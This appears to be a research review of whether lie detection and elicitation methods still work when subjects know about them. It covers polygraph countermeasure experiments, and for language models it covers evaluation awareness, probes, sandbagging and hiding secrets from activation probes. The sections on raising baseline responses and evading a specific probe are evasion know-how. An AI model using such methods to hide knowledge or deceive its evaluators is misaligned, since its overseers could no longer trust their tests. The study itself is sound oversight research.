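# Do lie detection and elicitation techniques still work when the subject knows about them?

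## How a test can fail when its subject knows about it

Lie detection is the attempt to tell whether a person is being truthful from something other than their word, such as sweating, brain waves, or the amount of detail in their account. It is one kind of *elicitation technique*, a procedure for finding out what a subject knows, intends or can do when the subject may prefer to hide it, whether or not the subject cooperates. For most of the twentieth century the subjects were people, mainly criminal suspects and the staff of police and security agencies. Researchers now also build elicitation techniques for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models can state falsehoods, withhold what they know, or deliberately perform below their ability on a test (*sandbagging*).

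Researchers usually establish a technique's accuracy by trying it on subjects whose secrets they already know, and the result holds for subjects who behave like those ones. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee's review of the field for the US National Research Council, gives the example of an airport X-ray machine, which may do very well in trials because nobody tried to disguise a weapon. Disguising the weapon is a *countermeasure*, a deliberate action by the subject to change the result of a test. The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and the review says its main accuracy figures for the polygraph describe "naïve examinees, untrained in countermeasures". That description excludes trained spies, and it may also exclude language models that have read the research on lie detection.

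### Reading a language model from outside and from inside

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces its answer one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, which depend on the text. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer computes, and they change only when somebody trains the model further. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on a modest set of examples, that changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

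A *black-box method* uses only a model's input and the text it produces. Examples include asking questions and using a *prefill*, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. A *white-box method* reads or changes the model's activations or weights. One example is *steering*, which adds a chosen list of numbers (a vector) to the activations to change what the model does. The human counterparts would be an interview and a brain scan, although no scanner reads a brain as completely as a researcher can read a model.

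The simplest white-box tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is a lie. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model that a real user was talking to it and the other that an evaluator was. For each pair they subtracted the activations at the last token of the evaluator prompt from those of the user prompt, averaged the 16 differences, and scaled the average to length one. That gives a direction *v* in the space of activations. For a new text *x* with activations *a*(*x*), the probe's score is

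*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *v*,

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. A high score indicates activations like those of the user prompts, a low score activations like those of the evaluator prompts. The procedure never requires the model to answer a question about itself, and that is its attraction for anyone who doubts the model's word.

To check whether a probe or any other method works, researchers need cases where they know the truth. They create these cases by deliberately giving a model a hidden behaviour, usually through fine-tuning, and call the result a *model organism*. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give advice suited to a female user but deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly. A technique succeeds on this model if it helps an auditor identify the user's gender.

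### Three kinds of knowledge

"The subject knows about the test" can mean any of three things, and which one is true affects what the subject can do.

*Knowledge of being tested* is simply knowing that a test is under way. A polygraph examinee always has it, because the examiner attaches sensors to the body. A language model usually has to infer it from the wording of a prompt or the look of a task. The ability to do so is called *evaluation awareness*. A model can recognize a test without mentioning this in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer.

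*Knowledge of the method* means the subject knows what the test measures and how the evaluator scores the result. A person can get it from a manual or an anti-polygraph website. A model can get it from a description in the prompt, published papers in its training data, or fine-tuning on documents that researchers write for the purpose. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. After fine-tuning, their own model could follow the rule. Researchers can use the same technique to teach a model how a lie detector works without mentioning the detector in the test prompt.

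*Practice with feedback* means that the subject has rehearsed or been trained against the test and has learned how well it did. A person might practise while watching the polygraph chart. A model practises through training examples in which an interrogator presses for the secret and the model is rewarded for answers that don't reveal it. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with implanted hidden behaviours, includes this kind of adversarial training and varies how thorough it is.

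A subject can practise against a test without understanding it. Training adjusts a model's weights towards whatever scored well, so a model trained against a detector could learn to evade it without any information that the detector exists. Someone can also know the polygraph's scoring rules by heart but never have tried to produce the right response at the right second. An experiment in which the subject only reads about a technique therefore gives no upper limit on what a practised subject could do.

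*Detection*, noticing that someone is applying a technique, is different from *resistance*, being able to prevent it from working. A driver who watches a nurse draw blood for an alcohol test has detected the test but can't change the alcohol level in the sample. A suspect who answers every question with the same three words may resist an interviewer's technique without noticing it. Results on language models also suggest that noticing a test is a poor guide to what follows. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures across open-weight models. Some measured how well a model recognised an evaluation, and others measured how far its behaviour shifted or how well researchers could steer it. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant.

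### What a test may depend on

Whether knowledge ruins a technique depends on why the technique works at all. There are four broad possibilities.

A test may depend on the subject not noticing it. For example, an evaluator might give a model a staged office task with a chance to cheat, then watch what it does. Behaviour is what a subject controls most easily, so knowing that it is being tested can be enough for the subject to defeat the test. It only has to guess which behaviour the evaluator wants to see.

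A test may depend on the subject misunderstanding it. Before a polygraph test, the examiner often stages a demonstration in which the examinee picks a card, answers "no" to every question about it, and then sees that the machine has found the lie. According to the National Research Council, in some versions the examiner already knows the card because the deck is stacked. The demonstration can frighten a guilty person into confessing, regardless of what the machine can measure. The council's committee points out that a confession made before the examiner has recorded any charts is evidence that the examination is useful, but not that the test is accurate. If the polygraph's successes rested on that fear alone, it would fail with "well-trained spies who know the test's limitations". Such a technique can still work when subjects know they are being tested, since the fear requires that knowledge,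 but it can fail when they know how the method works.

A test may depend on the subject *being unable to control the signal*. Few people can stop their palms from sweating by deciding to, but a subject seldom has to suppress a response. Polygraph tests compare the response to one question with the response to another, so it is enough to raise the response that serves as the baseline. Both responses therefore have to be involuntary. With language models, the signal is often the activations, and the evidence on whether a model can change them on request is recent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a model can recognise concepts in its own activations and whether it can control those activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) finds some control, but not much. Such limited control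 under instruction suggests that knowing about the method would not help a model much. Training is more of a concern, because it can change activations that the model could not have changed on request.

Finally, a test may work because concealment is hard even for a subject who fully understands the test. When an interviewer asks for details that can later be checked, a liar can either give few and look evasive or invent some and risk exposure. Knowing this does not improve the liar's options. Cywiński and colleagues rely on a similar argument for white-box methods. A model must represent its secret internally in order to act on it, so a model that erased the secret from its activations could no longer use it. The argument is sound, but a particular probe detects the secret in only one form, and a model that carried the same information in another form could still use it without being detected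 by that probe. Hiding the secret from the probe in use may therefore be very easy, even if hiding it from every possible probe is hard.

A technique can depend on several of these at once. The next eight cases include three from tests on people and five from tests on language models. Each case starts by identifying which of these the technique depends on, because that predicts which kind of knowledge should weaken it.

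### Measuring the loss

Suppose subjects fail a test if it marks them as deceptive and pass otherwise. *Sensitivity* is the share of deceptive subjects who fail. *Specificity* is the share of truthful subjects who pass. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, and with two possible verdicts, chance is 0.5.

Most tests produce a score, which becomes a verdict once someone chooses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more liars but also accuses more honest people. The *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar research) plots sensitivity against the share of truthful subjects who fail, at every possible threshold. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive subject scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. Chance is again 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is not the percentage of correct verdicts. In the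 National Research Council's standard model, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to 72.5% correct verdicts in each group at the threshold where both groups have the same error rate.

Studies of people often report an *effect size d* instead, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, then AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d* of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, a *d* of 1 gives 0.76 and a *d* of 2 gives 0.92.

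A test can fail in practice even when its AUC is unchanged. Suppose that knowing about the test lowers everyone's score by the same amount, whether or not they are lying. The AUC stays the same because the two groups are as far apart as before, but an evaluator who keeps the old threshold will miss more liars. A study of informed subjects should therefore report sensitivity at the threshold evaluators actually use, as well as the AUC.

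The table shows how a loss of sensitivity affects an evaluator who tests 1,000 subjects, 100 of them deceptive, with a specificity of 0.85. The test in the last row is useless because it flags 15% of subjects as deceptive whether or not they are honest.

| Sensitivity | Deceptive subjects who pass | Truthful subjects who pass | Deceptive share of those who pass | Correct verdicts overall | Balanced accuracy |
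|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 | 765 | 1.9% | 85% | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 765 | 6.1% | 81.5% | 0.675 |
| 0.15 (useless) | 85 | 765 | 10% | 78% | 0.50 |

With uninformed subjects, a pass cuts the chance that someone is deceptive from 10% to about 1.9%. If countermeasures bring sensitivity down to 0.50, a pass cuts it only to about 6.1%, roughly half the reduction. The share of correct verdicts falls only slightly, because most subjects are honest and the test clears them as often as before. If sensitivity dropped below 0.15, those who pass would be more deceptive on average than the group as a whole, and the test would be worse than no test.

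The evaluator may not notice any of this. When sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.50, the number of people who fail drops from 220 to 185. A test that still had a sensitivity of 0.85 would also fail 185 people in a group where only 5% were deceptive, so the evaluator could easily conclude that fewer subjects were deceptive.

When deception is rare, passing a test provides little information, even if nobody uses countermeasures. The National Research Council describes a hypothetical agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test that catches 8 of the spies. About 1,600 people fail, nearly all of them innocent, and the other two spies pass along with about 8,400 other employees. The council found that officials in several agencies nevertheless regarded an employee who had passed as "cleared", and it warned them not to relax other precautions for that reason.

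## The comparison question polygraph test

The comparison question test is the polygraph test examiners use most often. Its examinees always know they are being tested, but they differ in whether they know how the test works and whether they have practised trying to beat it.

### Questions, recordings and scores

An examiner investigating a theft asks two kinds of question. *Relevant questions* concern the crime itself, such as "Did you take that ring?" *Comparison questions*, which older studies call control questions, concern similar but vaguer misdeeds, such as taking something that belonged to someone else before the age of 18. The examiner adjusts the wording of the comparison questions until the examinee answers "no" to each. Since most people have taken something at some time, the "no" is probably a lie, or at least an answer the examinee feels unsure about. In the *directed-lie* variant,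 the examiner tells the examinee to answer the comparison questions falsely.

A guilty person lies in response to both kinds of question, but the lie about the crime is more dangerous, so it should produce the larger bodily response. An innocent person answers the relevant questions truthfully and should worry more about the comparison questions, because the answers to those may be untrue and the questions cast doubt on the person's character. The examiner therefore looks for which kind of question produces the larger response, not for a response unique to lying.

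Rovner (1979) describes the procedure in *The Effects of Information and Practice on the Accuracy of Physiological Detection*. The polygraph recorded four channels: skin conductance (which rises with sweating), breathing, relative blood pressure, and blood flow in a finger. The examiner asked ten questions, including three pairs of one comparison and one relevant question, and repeated the whole list at least three times, producing one chart each time. For every pair, a scorer compared the two responses in each channel and gave a number from −3 to +3, positive if the comparison question had produced the stronger response and negative if the relevant question had. Three charts with three pairs and four channels gave 36 numbers, so the total could range from −108 to +108. A total of +6 or more counted as truthful and −6 or less as deceptive. If the total fell in between, the examiner ran up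 to two more charts, and if those didn't lead to a decision, the result was inconclusive.

The test depends mainly on examinees being unable to control these responses, but also on their misunderstanding how it works. Rovner's examiner began with a version of the card demonstration that used numbers, then told every examinee that their lie had produced a large response. This was meant to make guilty people worry more about the relevant questions and innocent people worry more about the comparison questions.

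Knowledge of the method could therefore make the test less accurate in two ways. A guilty examinee who can tell the two kinds of question apart can try to respond more strongly to the comparison questions. An innocent examinee who learns that the examiner doesn't care about the answers to the comparison questions may stop worrying about them, and so have no reason to respond more strongly to them than to the relevant questions.

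### Accuracy with untrained examinees

The National Research Council's committee collected 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 polygraph examinations of people without training in countermeasures. The median AUC was 0.86, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.81 and 0.91. At a threshold with equal error rates for truthful and deceptive people, that range corresponds to roughly 73% to 83% correct verdicts. For the 37 datasets from comparison question tests, the median was 0.85. Even among studies where about 10% of truthful people failed the test, the share of deceptive people caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

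The committee thought even this range was too high for real investigations. Medical tests usually do worse in general use than in their early trials, because those trials use clear-cut cases and expert staff. The committee expected the same of the polygraph.

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) reached a more favourable result from 138 datasets, 59 of which appeared after the council had finished collecting. The correlation between the truth and the verdict was 0.69, counting an inconclusive verdict as halfway between the other two, which the paper converts to an AUC of 0.91. In 11 studies with middling results, 86% of the definite verdicts were correct.

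Their main opponents are the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, who argued in a 2019 review that the test still had a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. They doubt that laboratory results apply well to real suspects, who have far more to fear. Honts and colleagues reply that the correlation was higher in field studies (0.77) than in experiments (0.64), so experiments, if anything, understate the test's accuracy.

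That reply depends on the field studies, most of which rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. Suppose a test is no better than a coin toss and an examiner gives it to 100 guilty suspects. Fifty fail, the examiner interrogates them, and 20 confess. The 50 who pass are not interrogated. A researcher who later counts only the confirmed cases will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed, and report that the test catches 100% of liars. Real field studies may be less biased than this, but nobody can tell from the outside how biased they are. Honts and colleagues point to two field studies that used a paired testing procedure instead of confessions and got similar results (0.72 and 0.80), but the critics do not accept that procedure either.

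In the experiments alone, offering subjects a reward made no significant difference to accuracy, so the claim that the test works better when more is at stake rests almost entirely on the field studies. Handler works for Converus, which sells lie detection technology, and Honts and colleagues note that many researchers on both sides have a professional interest in the polygraph, some as expert witnesses against it.

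The two sides disagree less about informed examinees. Honts and colleagues did not analyse the effect of countermeasures, but they accept that experiments have shown the test to be vulnerable to them. They consider the evidence still anecdotal on how often people use countermeasures in real examinations and how well they work there.

### The Utah experiment

Rovner ran his experiment at the University of Utah under the psychologist David Raskin. The only earlier published study of well-informed examinees, by David Lykken in 1960, had used a different kind of test. Rovner recruited men through a newspaper advertisement that offered $7.50 and a possible bonus of $10. Of 84 recruits, 72 completed the experiment. Among the 12 who did not, four refused on moral grounds to steal, and one confessed to the examiner during the interview.

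Half of the 72 participants committed a mock theft. They went to a secretary's office, asked for a professor who didn't exist, waited out of sight until the secretary left, and took a ring from a cash box in her desk. The other half heard a general description of the theft and left the floor for 15 minutes. Both guilty and innocent participants would receive the bonus if they appeared truthful.

Rovner had randomly assigned the men to three groups of 24, each with 12 guilty and 12 innocent members, for the next 40 minutes. The first group waited and read magazines. The second read a booklet and also heard it read aloud. It explained the theory of the test, the two kinds of question, the responses that examiners look for, and various physical and mental countermeasures. The third group received the same information and then took two practice polygraph tests. After each one, they could look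 at their charts and discuss their performance with an experimenter. An examiner then gave the real test, and another experimenter scored the charts. Neither knew whether a man was guilty or which group he was in.

| Preparation | Correct | Innocent men judged deceptive | Guilty men judged truthful | Inconclusive | Correct share of definite verdicts | Mean score, innocent | Mean score, guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
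| None | 21 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 95.5% | +18.1 | −12.6 |
| Information | 21 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 95.5% | +15.2 | −10.9 |
| Information and practice | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 71.4% | +5.6 | −5.7 |

Information alone did not change the verdicts. With practice, accuracy fell to 71%, and the average scores of both the innocent and the guilty men moved to just inside the inconclusive range. Rovner's reported test statistics for the gap between guilty and innocent men imply effect sizes *d* of about 2.5, 2.2 and 1.1 for the three groups. If the scores follow bell curves, the corresponding AUCs are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.79. A different threshold would therefore not have restored the lost accuracy, because the scores of the guilty and innocent men had moved closer together.

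Rovner concluded that practice had mainly weakened the test for innocent people, and the average scores support him. The innocent men's average was 12.5 points lower with practice than without any preparation, while the guilty men's moved only 6.9 points towards zero, and only the innocent men's change was statistically significant. The verdicts are less one-sided, with three errors in each direction. An agency looking for spies would be more alarmed by the rise in guilty men who passed, from none to three out of 12. In groups this small, however, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The reassuring result for the second group is just as uncertain, since even if 20% of informed guilty people can pass the test, a group of 12 might still include no one who did.

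The scores from the separate channels hint at what practice did. In the guilty men who had practised, skin conductance contributed −5.5 of the average total of −5.7, and the other three channels together contributed almost nothing. Skin conductance still identified the guilty men about as well as it had in the informed group without practice. Among the innocent men who had practised, it barely indicated innocence, averaging +0.6 compared with +6.0 for those without preparation. Rovner's statistical tests confirmed a difference between the groups only for blood pressure, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

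Only one of the 12 innocent men who had practised reported using countermeasures, so these don't explain what happened to the group. More likely, the comparison questions worried the men less because they had already answered similar questions twice, when their answers had no consequences. Of the 12 guilty men, 11 reported using countermeasures, but the three who passed had used common ones that failed for others. Rovner thought the combination of information and feedback was responsible. His experiment can't separate the two because no group practised without the booklet, although he cites earlier work in which merely having taken a polygraph test before made no difference.

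He thought the results probably showed the most that such preparation could achieve, because the men took the real test right after practising on a nearly identical one and had only $10 to lose. But they had practised only twice, and in later experiments with better coaching, considerably more guilty people passed.

### Reading a book and improvising

Forty minutes with a booklet might be too little time to prepare, so Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, gave half of their 40 participants a week with a book on the test that covered countermeasures. Half of the participants with the book, and half of those without it, were guilty of a mock crime, and the rest were innocent. The book had no significant effect on the test's validity, and Honts and Alloway concluded that worries about guilty people learning from freely available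 material seem unfounded.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten informed guilty people. With ten people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. It also used a directed-lie test, in which the examiner openly tells people which questions to lie to, so people had less to learn from the book than they would have with the probable-lie version. However, the result agrees with Rovner's, and together the two experiments make it unlikely that reading alone ruins the test.

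Many people try to influence the result without any instruction. In *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988) questioned 65 subjects from four mock-crime experiments and found that 60% of the guilty ones had tried to do so, with no detectable effect on the outcomes. Scorers reached the right verdict in 80% of cases, the wrong one in 3%, and none in 17%.

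In a larger study, *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) tested 192 people, half of whom had stolen an envelope containing a dollar. Afterwards, 90% of the guilty and 46% of the innocent said they had used at least one countermeasure. As in the smaller study, this didn't improve the guilty people's scores. Innocent people who had used one looked guiltier than those who hadn't, with average scores of −3.9 and +4.6 respectively.

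The countermeasures may not have caused the lower scores. People were not randomly assigned to use them, and the innocent people who did may have been the most nervous about the accusation, which would lower their scores anyway. Similarly, Honts and Alloway found that people who reported using countermeasures looked less truthful, but if guilty people in their experiment used countermeasures more often than innocent ones, some of that association would reflect guilt.

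Improvised countermeasures probably fail because most of them don't target the difference between responses to the relevant and comparison questions. A guilty person has to reverse that difference to pass. Reducing or increasing all responses can at most make the test inconclusive, as Honts, Amato and Gordon point out. People who improvise mostly try to stay calm or to talk themselves out of feeling guilty. Even Rovner's informed subjects mainly did this, although the booklet had explained the scoring. After the test, a third of those who had read it couldn't correctly identify the two kinds of question.

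### Expert training

Coaching can help guilty people beat the test. Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) recruited 120 people from the general community for *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*. Twenty were innocent and 100 were guilty of a mock crime, and 80 of the guilty were trained in a physical or mental countermeasure. In this and similar experiments, a research assistant coached the subjects individually, imitating what a hostile intelligence service might do for its agents. About half of the trained subjects beat the test, according to the summary by Honts, Amato and Gordon.

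If half of the guilty pass, the test's sensitivity is at most 0.50, as in the middle row of the table in the previous section. A larger share passed than in Rovner's practice group, where three out of 12 did, but with so few men the two results are statistically compatible.

The National Research Council's committee accepted that countermeasures "that can be learned fairly easily" may let a deceptive person pass. It read the evidence as suggesting that physical countermeasures work better than mental ones, and that a combination is probably most effective. But it was cautious because all of the experiments involved mock crimes, the subjects had little to lose, and most experiments used research assistants as examiners instead of skilled interrogators. Most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts and his collaborators, so the committee wanted other laboratories to repeat the work.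 Researchers had also rarely checked whether a countermeasure changed the bodily response it was meant to change, which makes it hard to explain why one works and another doesn't.

These objections mean that the experiments could either overstate or understate how well countermeasures work in practice. A suspect who faces prison may be too frightened to carry out a countermeasure well, and an experienced examiner may unsettle him further. But the training in these experiments was very short, and an intelligence service could train someone for months, using a polygraph for feedback. The committee found no published research on people who were both highly motivated and extensively trained, who are the people that matter most to an agency using the polygraph to look for spies.

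The dependence on one research group is a weakness, but its members generally support the polygraph. Raskin helped to develop the scoring method, and Honts has defended the test for decades. Bias is therefore a less likely explanation for their finding that the test fails against about half of coached subjects.

### Whether examiners notice

Examiners did poorly at recognising countermeasures in two studies, although they commonly say they can do it. If they could, the loss of accuracy would matter less, because an agency could repeat the test or disregard its result. The experienced examiners in the 1988 study did not spot improvised countermeasures. In the 2001 study, three instructors from the US Department of Defense's polygraph school used the charts to rate how likely it was that each person had used countermeasures. Their ratings were no better than guessing (an average correlation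 of −0.01 with what people had actually done), and the instructors hardly agreed with one another (an average correlation of 0.27).

Those countermeasures had little effect on guilty people's scores, so they may also have left little trace on the charts. For trained subjects, the National Research Council's committee reported that a 1987 experiment suggested detection was possible, but later work by the same group found that examiners did it poorly. Motion sensors can pick up some physical countermeasures. The committee found no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones, and no research on whether training would help them.

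Despite this, several US agencies told the committee that an examinee they judge to be using countermeasures may face the same consequences as one who fails. An Ohio police examiner testified in 1999 that people use countermeasures only to cover deception. The results of the 2001 study contradict this. The three instructors identified supposed countermeasures 44 times, and in almost half of these cases the person was innocent.

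In security screening the proportion would be far higher, because spies are so rare. The council's hypothetical agency has 10 spies among 10,000 employees. If all 10 spies and one in 20 of the other employees used countermeasures, about 500 of the 510 people using them would be innocent of spying. Even an examiner who recognised every countermeasure would be wrong about 98% of the time if he took its use as a sign of espionage.

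## Tests for concealed knowledge: skin responses, brain waves and brain scans

An innocent person can fail the comparison question test by worrying more about the accusation than about the comparison questions. Some psychologists therefore want examiners to look for knowledge of the crime instead of lies about it. The procedure for this is the *concealed information test*, which older studies call the guilty knowledge test.

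Suppose a thief took a gold watch and the police have told nobody what was stolen. The examiner asks whether the thief took a diamond ring, a necklace, a gold watch, a bracelet or a brooch, and records the examinee's response to each. The watch is the *true item* and the other four are *neutral items*. All five are equally plausible to someone who knows nothing about the theft, so no item should consistently produce a stronger response than the others. But the thief recognises the watch and should respond more strongly to it. The examiner asks several such questions about different details, and infers that the examinee knows about the crime if the true items consistently produce the strongest responses.

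Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, attributes these responses mainly to the *orienting response*, an involuntary reaction to anything new or significant. Sweating increases, breathing becomes shallower and the heart slows. The theory predicts that the true item will stand out more when it comes up less often, and experiments confirm this. But the heart can stay slow for 15 seconds, much longer than in an ordinary orienting response, so the effort of holding back a reaction may also contribute. Either way, the examinee doesn't have to lie, or even speak, for the test to work.

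The test also doesn't require the examinee to misunderstand it. Wanting to beat it even seems to make detection easier. In the skin conductance experiments that Ben-Shakhar reviews, the average effect size *d* was 1.89 when participants were offered a reward for avoiding detection or told to avoid it, and 1.45 otherwise. But the test does depend on the examinee being unable to control their responses to either the neutral items or the true one.

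Knowing how the test works should therefore affect guilty and innocent people differently. Anyone who recognises the true item knows which response is incriminating, but an innocent person can't identify that item even with a full explanation of the method. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, tested 80 innocent people and taught half of them a countermeasure. Neither half reacted more strongly to the true items than chance would predict.

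### The risk to an innocent person

If an innocent person is equally likely to react most strongly to any of *k* items, the chance that it will be the true one is 1/*k*. The chance of this happening on all of *n* questions is

(1/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With five items per question, the chance is 1 in 5 for one question, 1 in 25 for two, 1 in 125 for three and 1 in 3,125 for five. This assumes that responses to different questions are independent and that no item stands out for an unrelated reason. People tend to react more to the first item, for example, so examiners often start each question with an extra item and ignore the response to it.

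An examiner who required the strongest reaction to be to the true item on every question would miss most guilty people, because they may have forgotten a detail or may react to a neutral item by chance. The table shows the effect of less strict rules, assuming a guilty person reacts most strongly to the true item on 70% of questions. The last column assumes that countermeasures lower this to 50%.

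| Questions | True items that must produce the strongest response | Innocent people who fail | Guilty people who fail | Guilty people who fail despite countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.03% | 17% | 3% |
| 5 | at least 4 | 0.7% | 53% | 19% |
| 10 | at least 6 | 0.6% | 85% | 38% |

Doubling the number of questions catches far more guilty people while barely changing the risk that innocent people fail. Countermeasures used by guilty people don't change that risk. They make a pass weaker evidence that someone lacks the knowledge, but a fail is still strong evidence that they have it.

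Experiments consistently show that the number of different questions affects how well the test works. In *Effects of questions' repetition on the efficiency of the guilty knowledge test*, Ben-Shakhar and Elaad (2002) measured skin conductance and obtained AUCs of 0.68 with one question, 0.81 with four and 0.99 with 12. Asking many different questions worked better than repeating one or a few many times.

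Real investigations seldom provide 12 secret details. According to Ben-Shakhar, the Japanese police, who run about 5,000 of these tests a year, typically ask five questions. One researcher estimated that the FBI could have found the four details needed for a test in only about 13% of its polygraph cases. In the two published field studies, both from Israel, examiners asked an average of about two questions. They wrongly classed only 2% of innocent suspects as guilty in one study and 5% in the other, but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. These figures probably understate what the method can do, because the examiners asked so few questions and had just given the same suspects a comparison question test, which may have dulled the suspects' responses.

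These tests no longer protect innocent people who have learned the details of the crime from a newspaper or the police. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) describes a brain-wave experiment in which people who knew the details of a mock crime but hadn't committed it were "essentially indistinguishable" from those who had. A positive result therefore shows only that the examinee knows details of the crime, and the investigator still has to find out how they learned them.

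### Accuracy without countermeasures

A 2014 meta-analysis by Meijer and colleagues combined the laboratory experiments on four measures, including the *P300*, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. The last column of the table shows each measure's average effect size converted to an AUC, assuming that the scores follow bell curves.

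| Measure | Sign of recognition | Effect size *d* | Corresponding AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | More sweating | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| Respiration | Shallower or slower breathing | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Heart rate | A slower heartbeat | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| P300 | A larger wave | 1.89 | 0.91 |

Skin conductance alone thus does about as well in the laboratory as the full comparison question test, which has a median AUC of 0.85. The P300's lead over skin conductance is less impressive than it looks, because it appeared only in experiments where the true items were personal facts, such as the participant's own name, and not in those with mock crimes. Ben-Shakhar also noted that 80% of the P300 studies in an earlier version of the analysis came from one laboratory, J. Peter Rosenfeld's at Northwestern University.

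### Lykken's informed subjects

David Lykken, who made the method widely known among researchers, tested in 1960 whether people who understood it could beat it. His 20 subjects included medical students, psychologists, psychiatrists and secretaries. Each had earlier answered 25 questions about themselves, such as their mother's first name and the street they had lived on as a child. Lykken's assistants then read out each question with six possible answers while recording the subject's skin conductance. The first answer was a filler, and the other five belonged to five different people, including the subject. The assistants had to work out which of the five was the subject from the skin responses alone.

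The subjects had more help than most people who take a lie detector test. Each heard a 15-minute lecture on the skin response and the principle of the test, then practised producing responses at will in front of the recorder. They were also told the best strategy, which was to produce responses of varying size to the neutral items in as random a pattern as possible. Anyone who beat the test would win $10.

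Lykken's scoring system, which he had fixed in advance, identified all 20 people correctly, whereas guessing would have been right one time in five.

The scoring method was probably important. For each question, the scorer ranked the five responses from largest to smallest and noted the rank of the answer that belonged to a given person. If that person wasn't the subject, the 25 ranks should have been spread evenly, with about five of each. Each occurrence of a rank beyond the fifth earned a point, so a perfectly even spread scored 0 and 25 identical ranks scored 20. A subject who increased their responses to all the neutral answers would make the true answers rank last repeatedly, which is as revealing as making them rank first. To avoid detection, subjects had to make the ranks of their own 25 answers look random, which is difficult because people find it hard to behave randomly.

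But Lykken's test was easier than an investigator's would be. It used 25 true answers, which were among the most familiar facts in the subjects' lives, and the scorer only had to choose the likeliest of five people. An examiner with a single suspect has to decide whether the score is high enough to show knowledge. One of Lykken's subjects scored 86% as high on another person's answers as on his own. The scorer still identified him correctly, but an examiner using a fixed threshold might have missed him. The experiment shows that knowing the method and briefly practising a response don't necessarily defeat a long test, but not whether they would defeat a test with five questions about a crime.

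### Raising the baseline

A guilty examinee could try to weaken the response to the true item or strengthen the responses to the neutral ones. Weakening the response is difficult because recognition triggers it before the examinee can decide anything, and making a special effort on one item makes that item more significant. In *Effects of mental countermeasures on psychophysiological detection in the guilty knowledge test*, Elaad and Ben-Shakhar compared people who tried to detach themselves mentally from the true item with people who did so throughout the test. According to Elaad and Zvi's summary, targeting the true item made it easier to detect from skin conductance, while detachment throughout the test made it harder.

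Examinees can strengthen a response with any physical or mental act that is itself arousing. As with the comparison question test, raising the baseline is enough. Scorers usually convert each response into a standard score, which is its distance from the average response to the same question divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the true item produces a response of 1.0 and each of four neutral items a response of 0.4. The true item's standard score is 2.0. If the examinee raises two of the neutral responses to 1.0, that score drops to 0.8, even though the response to the true item hasn't changed. Raising all four to 1.0 would bring it to zero, and raising them further would make it negative. Lykken's scoring would detect that last pattern, but an average of standard scores would make the examinee look innocent.

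In later experiments, guilty people who received instructions of this kind were harder to detect from skin conductance. Ben-Shakhar and Dolev (1996), in *Psychophysiological detection through the guilty knowledge technique*, staged a mock crime and compared innocent people with three guilty groups. One group received no advice, one received instructions for a mental countermeasure, and one received the same instructions and practised. Detection from skin conductance fell significantly in both groups with instructions, and practice made no further difference. The countermeasure had no effect on detection from breathing.

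Information alone did not affect the accuracy of Rovner's polygraph test, but practice reduced it. A likely reason for the difference is that his booklet explained a theory and listed many countermeasures, whereas Ben-Shakhar and Dolev gave people one thing to do and told them when to do it. In a concealed information test, the right moment is also obvious to anyone who is guilty.

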